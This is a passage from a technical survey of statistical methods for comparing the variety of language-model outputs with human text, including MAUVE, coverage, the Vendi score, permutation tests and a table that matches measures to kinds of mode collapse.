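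The test had a median power of 77.4 percent against versions of a model with reduced numerical precision or a hidden watermark, using 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt. It flagged 11 of the 31 commercial services that Gao and colleagues checked in summer 2024. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found power below 20 percent against reduced-precision versions of smaller models. It also found that the MMD could be large between two copies of the same model running on different software, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that a company has swapped the model.

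This position-by-position kernel is less suitable for comparing human and model text, because one extra word at the start shifts every later word by one position. On open-ended stories, the statistic would mostly measure how often the model repeats its openings word for word.

*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a measure designed for comparing human and model text. It embeds both samples, divides the pooled embeddings into clusters with k-means, and records each sample's share of texts in each cluster. Let $P$ and $Q$ be these two lists of shares. For every weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the method blends them into $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$ and computes the pair

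$$\left(e^{-c\,D(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,D(P\|R_\lambda)}\right),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $c$ is a constant, usually 5. The pairs trace a curve, and the score is the area under it. Identical shares give a score of 1, and samples with no cluster in common give a score close to 0.

MAUVE can detect missing clusters and wrong proportions, but it cannot detect narrowing inside a cluster, which leaves the cluster shares unchanged. Swapping the two samples does not change the score, so it cannot show which one lacks a cluster. High dimension affects MAUVE through the clustering, since irrelevant coordinates can hide clusters just as they hide nearest neighbours. The score has no p-value, but a researcher can get one by keeping the clusters fixed and reshuffling the sample labels.

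### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Some nearest-neighbour measures try to separate realism from variety. Let $x_1,\dots,x_m$ be the reference points and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the generated ones. Draw a ball around each point that just reaches its $k$th nearest neighbour in its own sample, and let $r_k$ be the radius. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac1n\,\#\{j:\ \|y_j-x_i\|\le r_k(x_i)\text{ for some }i\},$$

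$$\text{recall}=\frac1m\,\#\{i:\ \|x_i-y_j\|\le r_k(y_j)\text{ for some }j\}.$$

Precision is the share of generated points that fall in some reference ball, and recall is the share of reference points that fall in some generated ball. Low recall is supposed to indicate poor variety. But an isolated generated point has a very large ball, which can take in many reference points that the model does not imitate at all. To avoid this, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two measures that use only the reference balls:

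$$\text{density}=\frac1{kn}\,\#\{(i,j):\ \|x_i-y_j\|\le r_k(x_i)\},$$

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1m\,\#\{i:\ \|x_i-y_j\|\le r_k(x_i)\text{ for some }j\}.$$

If the distributions are equal, density averages 1 and coverage averages

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{m-i}{m+n-i},$$

whatever the dimension. With $k=5$ and large samples of equal size, that is 0.969. Precision and recall have no such simple formula, and Naeem and colleagues found that their values for identical distributions differed considerably between simulated data and embeddings of photographs.

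Coverage is closely related to the edge count. A reference ball contains a generated point exactly when at least one of the reference point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the pool is generated. So coverage is the share of reference points with at least one outgoing cross-edge, and for $k=1$ it equals $1-R_1/m$. A permutation test on the same fixed graph gives a valid p-value for coverage.

Coverage can be much more sensitive to missing modes than the edge count. With 100 points per sample and $k=5$, about 3 reference points have no generated neighbour if the distributions are equal, and the standard deviation is roughly 2 or 3. If the model drops one well-separated mode that makes up 10 percent of the reference distribution, the number rises to about 12, which is clearly too many for equal distributions. The same collapse adds only about 26 within-sample edges to a count whose standard deviation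 is about 20. Coverage does better because it counts points whose neighbours all come from the reference sample, which are rare unless something is missing. This advantage disappears if the missing mode contributes $k$ or fewer reference points, because some of their neighbours must then lie in other modes.

Coverage and recall both become misleading in high dimension if the generated sample is narrower than the reference sample. Suppose the two have the same centre, but the variance in every coordinate is 1 for the reference sample and 0.8 for the generated sample, so the model's standard deviation is only 11 percent too low. Squared distances per coordinate are then close to 2 between reference points, 1.6 between generated points and 1.8 between the samples. Every reference ball therefore contains generated points, which gives a perfect coverage of 1, but no generated ball contains a reference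 point, which gives the worst possible recall of 0.

Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, proved a general version for reference points on a sphere. Unless the sample size grows exponentially with the dimension, precision tends to 1 for any continuous distribution inside the sphere and to 0 for one outside it, even if the one outside is much closer to it. Recall has the same problem with the two samples exchanged, so a model that is slightly too narrow can look far less varied than one that is much too wide.

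They suggest taking the smaller of recall and coverage. In the example, this gives 0 instead of a misleading 1. But a generated sample that is too wide also scores 0, because its points lie outside the reference balls, so the combined measure does not distinguish too little variety from too much. Reporting the two separately is more informative, since low recall with high coverage indicates a narrow sample.

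Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran six pairs of these measures through simple checks on artificial data, and every measure failed several. Recall responded correctly to a difference in standard deviation but not when nine of ten modes became rarer together, while coverage responded correctly only to the second change. None of the measures detected a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones. In the check that Räisä and colleagues call "mode collapse", the generated distribution is a single wide component that covers both real modes, so failing it is little evidence about whether a measure can detect missing outputs.

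### Measuring variety within each sample

A more direct approach is to measure the variety of each sample separately and compare the results. The most common measure is the average similarity or distance over all pairs. For embeddings of length 1, one minus the average cosine is almost exactly the total variance, so this measure is well suited to detecting a loss of spread in every direction. In Chen's simulation with 200 points in 100 dimensions, where one distribution's standard deviation was 8 percent larger than the other's, $Z_d$ averaged 3.86 in absolute value. By a normal approximation, the difference between the average squared distances within the two samples would be more than seven standard deviations from zero.

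The same average is a poor measure of how many kinds of output there are. Going from 10 equally common topics to 50 reduces the share of pairs on the same topic only from 10 to 2 percent, so the average over all pairs barely changes. This may be why it did badly in Su and colleagues' benchmark on Wikipedia sentences, which compared 21 embedding-based measures of variety. On real sentences, its correlation with the true order of the data sets was about half what it was on simulated points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

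The Vendi score is an alternative that did better. For $n$ outputs with a similarity matrix $K$ whose diagonal entries are 1, let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. They add up to 1, and the score is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Bigr).$$

The Vendi score equals 1 if all $n$ outputs are identical and $n$ if no two are at all similar, so it measures the effective number of different outputs. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers it to average distance because it uses all the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. Suppose one writer produces ten unrelated stories ten times each, and another produces one story 31 times and 69 others once each. The average similarity is about 0.09 for both writers, but the Vendi scores are 10 and about 34. The second writer has far more stories but also repeats one of them far more often, so neither number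 describes the collapse completely.

In Su and colleagues' simulations, the Vendi score ordered data sets reliably in every dimension they tried, from 256 to 4,096. The choice of encoder matters more than the dimension, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares scores only under the same encoder, and computes them separately for each context before averaging. If all embeddings share a large common component, one eigenvalue of the similarity matrix dominates and limits the Vendi score, a problem the nearest-neighbour graph does not have. For example, a sample with E5-large's average cosine similarity of 0.696 cannot have a Vendi score above about 15, however varied the texts are.

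Counting distinct answers avoids embedding distances if people or a trained classifier decide which answers are the same. It can also reveal the loss of many rare modes, which the edge count misses. In the earlier example, a model lacked 400 rare kinds of text that made up 10 percent of the reference distribution. A reference sample of 800 texts would contain about 70 of those kinds, and the generated sample would contain none. The count grows with the number of texts, so the two samples must be the same size.

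The birthday-paradox estimate uses repetitions to estimate how many outputs a model can produce. If $M$ outputs are equally likely, $n$ independent draws contain $n(n-1)/(2M)$ matching pairs on average, so dividing the total number of pairs by the number of matching pairs estimates $M$. With a million possible outputs, about 1,400 draws are enough to expect one match. The estimate can be far too low when some outputs are more common than others, so it is best read as a measure of repetition. For instance, 56 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's stories in Hamilton and Mimno's collection had the same title. Even if every other story had a unique title, two randomly chosen titles would match about 31 percent of the time, and the estimate would be about three titles.

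### Testing a difference in variety

To test whether the reference sample is more varied, a researcher computes the same diversity measure on both samples, subtracts the generated sample's value from the reference sample's, and repeats this after each reshuffling of the labels. In the earlier example of eight points on a line, the average distance between two points is 3.48 in the reference sample and 0.37 in the generated one. Only two of the 70 labellings give a difference at least this large, so the one-sided p-value is $2/70\approx0.03$. The cross-edge count gave a p-value of 0.26 for the same points.

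The test must reshuffle individual texts rather than pairs of texts. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) uses Welch's t-test to compare similarities among human responses with those among model responses. That t-test assumes independent observations, but 100 responses form 4,950 pairs, and each response appears in 99 of them. Treating the pairs as independent can make the p-value much too small.

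Even a correct permutation test tests the null hypothesis $F=G$, not equal variety. If human and model texts differ in style, every reshuffled sample mixes the two styles, so the difference in variety between reshuffled samples may fluctuate more or less than the difference between real samples would. With large samples, resampling texts separately within each original sample gives a confidence interval for the difference in variety without assuming $F=G$.

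A deeper limitation is that two samples can be equally varied but differ in content, as in the example of "tea" and "coffee". This also happens if a model drops a human genre and adds a new one that is equally common and equally varied. Only a comparison between the samples can detect these failures.

In a similar example from medical advice, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible options, to 25 physicians once and to 12 language models ten times each. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. The median over the dilemmas was 0.855 for the physicians and 0 for 11 of the 12 models. The models' entropy also had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.005 on average), so the models did not vary more where physicians disagreed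 more. More random sampling might raise a model's average entropy to the physicians' level, but a test of average entropy would then miss that the model's answers still varied on the wrong dilemmas.

### Which measure suits which collapse?

| Collapse | Suitable measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A few whole modes missing | Coverage with a permutation test; $Z_w$ | A difference in style has the same effect |
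| Many rare modes missing | Count of distinct answers | Needs a rule for when two answers are the same |
| Modes in the wrong proportions | MAUVE with a permutation test; $Z_w$ | The model may be as varied as people |
| Less spread in every direction | Average distance within each sample; generalised kernel test; $Z_d$ | Differences in text length can look the same |
| Less spread in a few directions | Trained classifier | May learn style instead |
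| The same outputs repeated | Birthday-paradox estimate; Vendi score | Can hide a long tail of rare outputs |
| Normal variety in each attribute, but fewer combinations | Trained classifier; count of distinct combinations | Someone has to label the attributes for the count |
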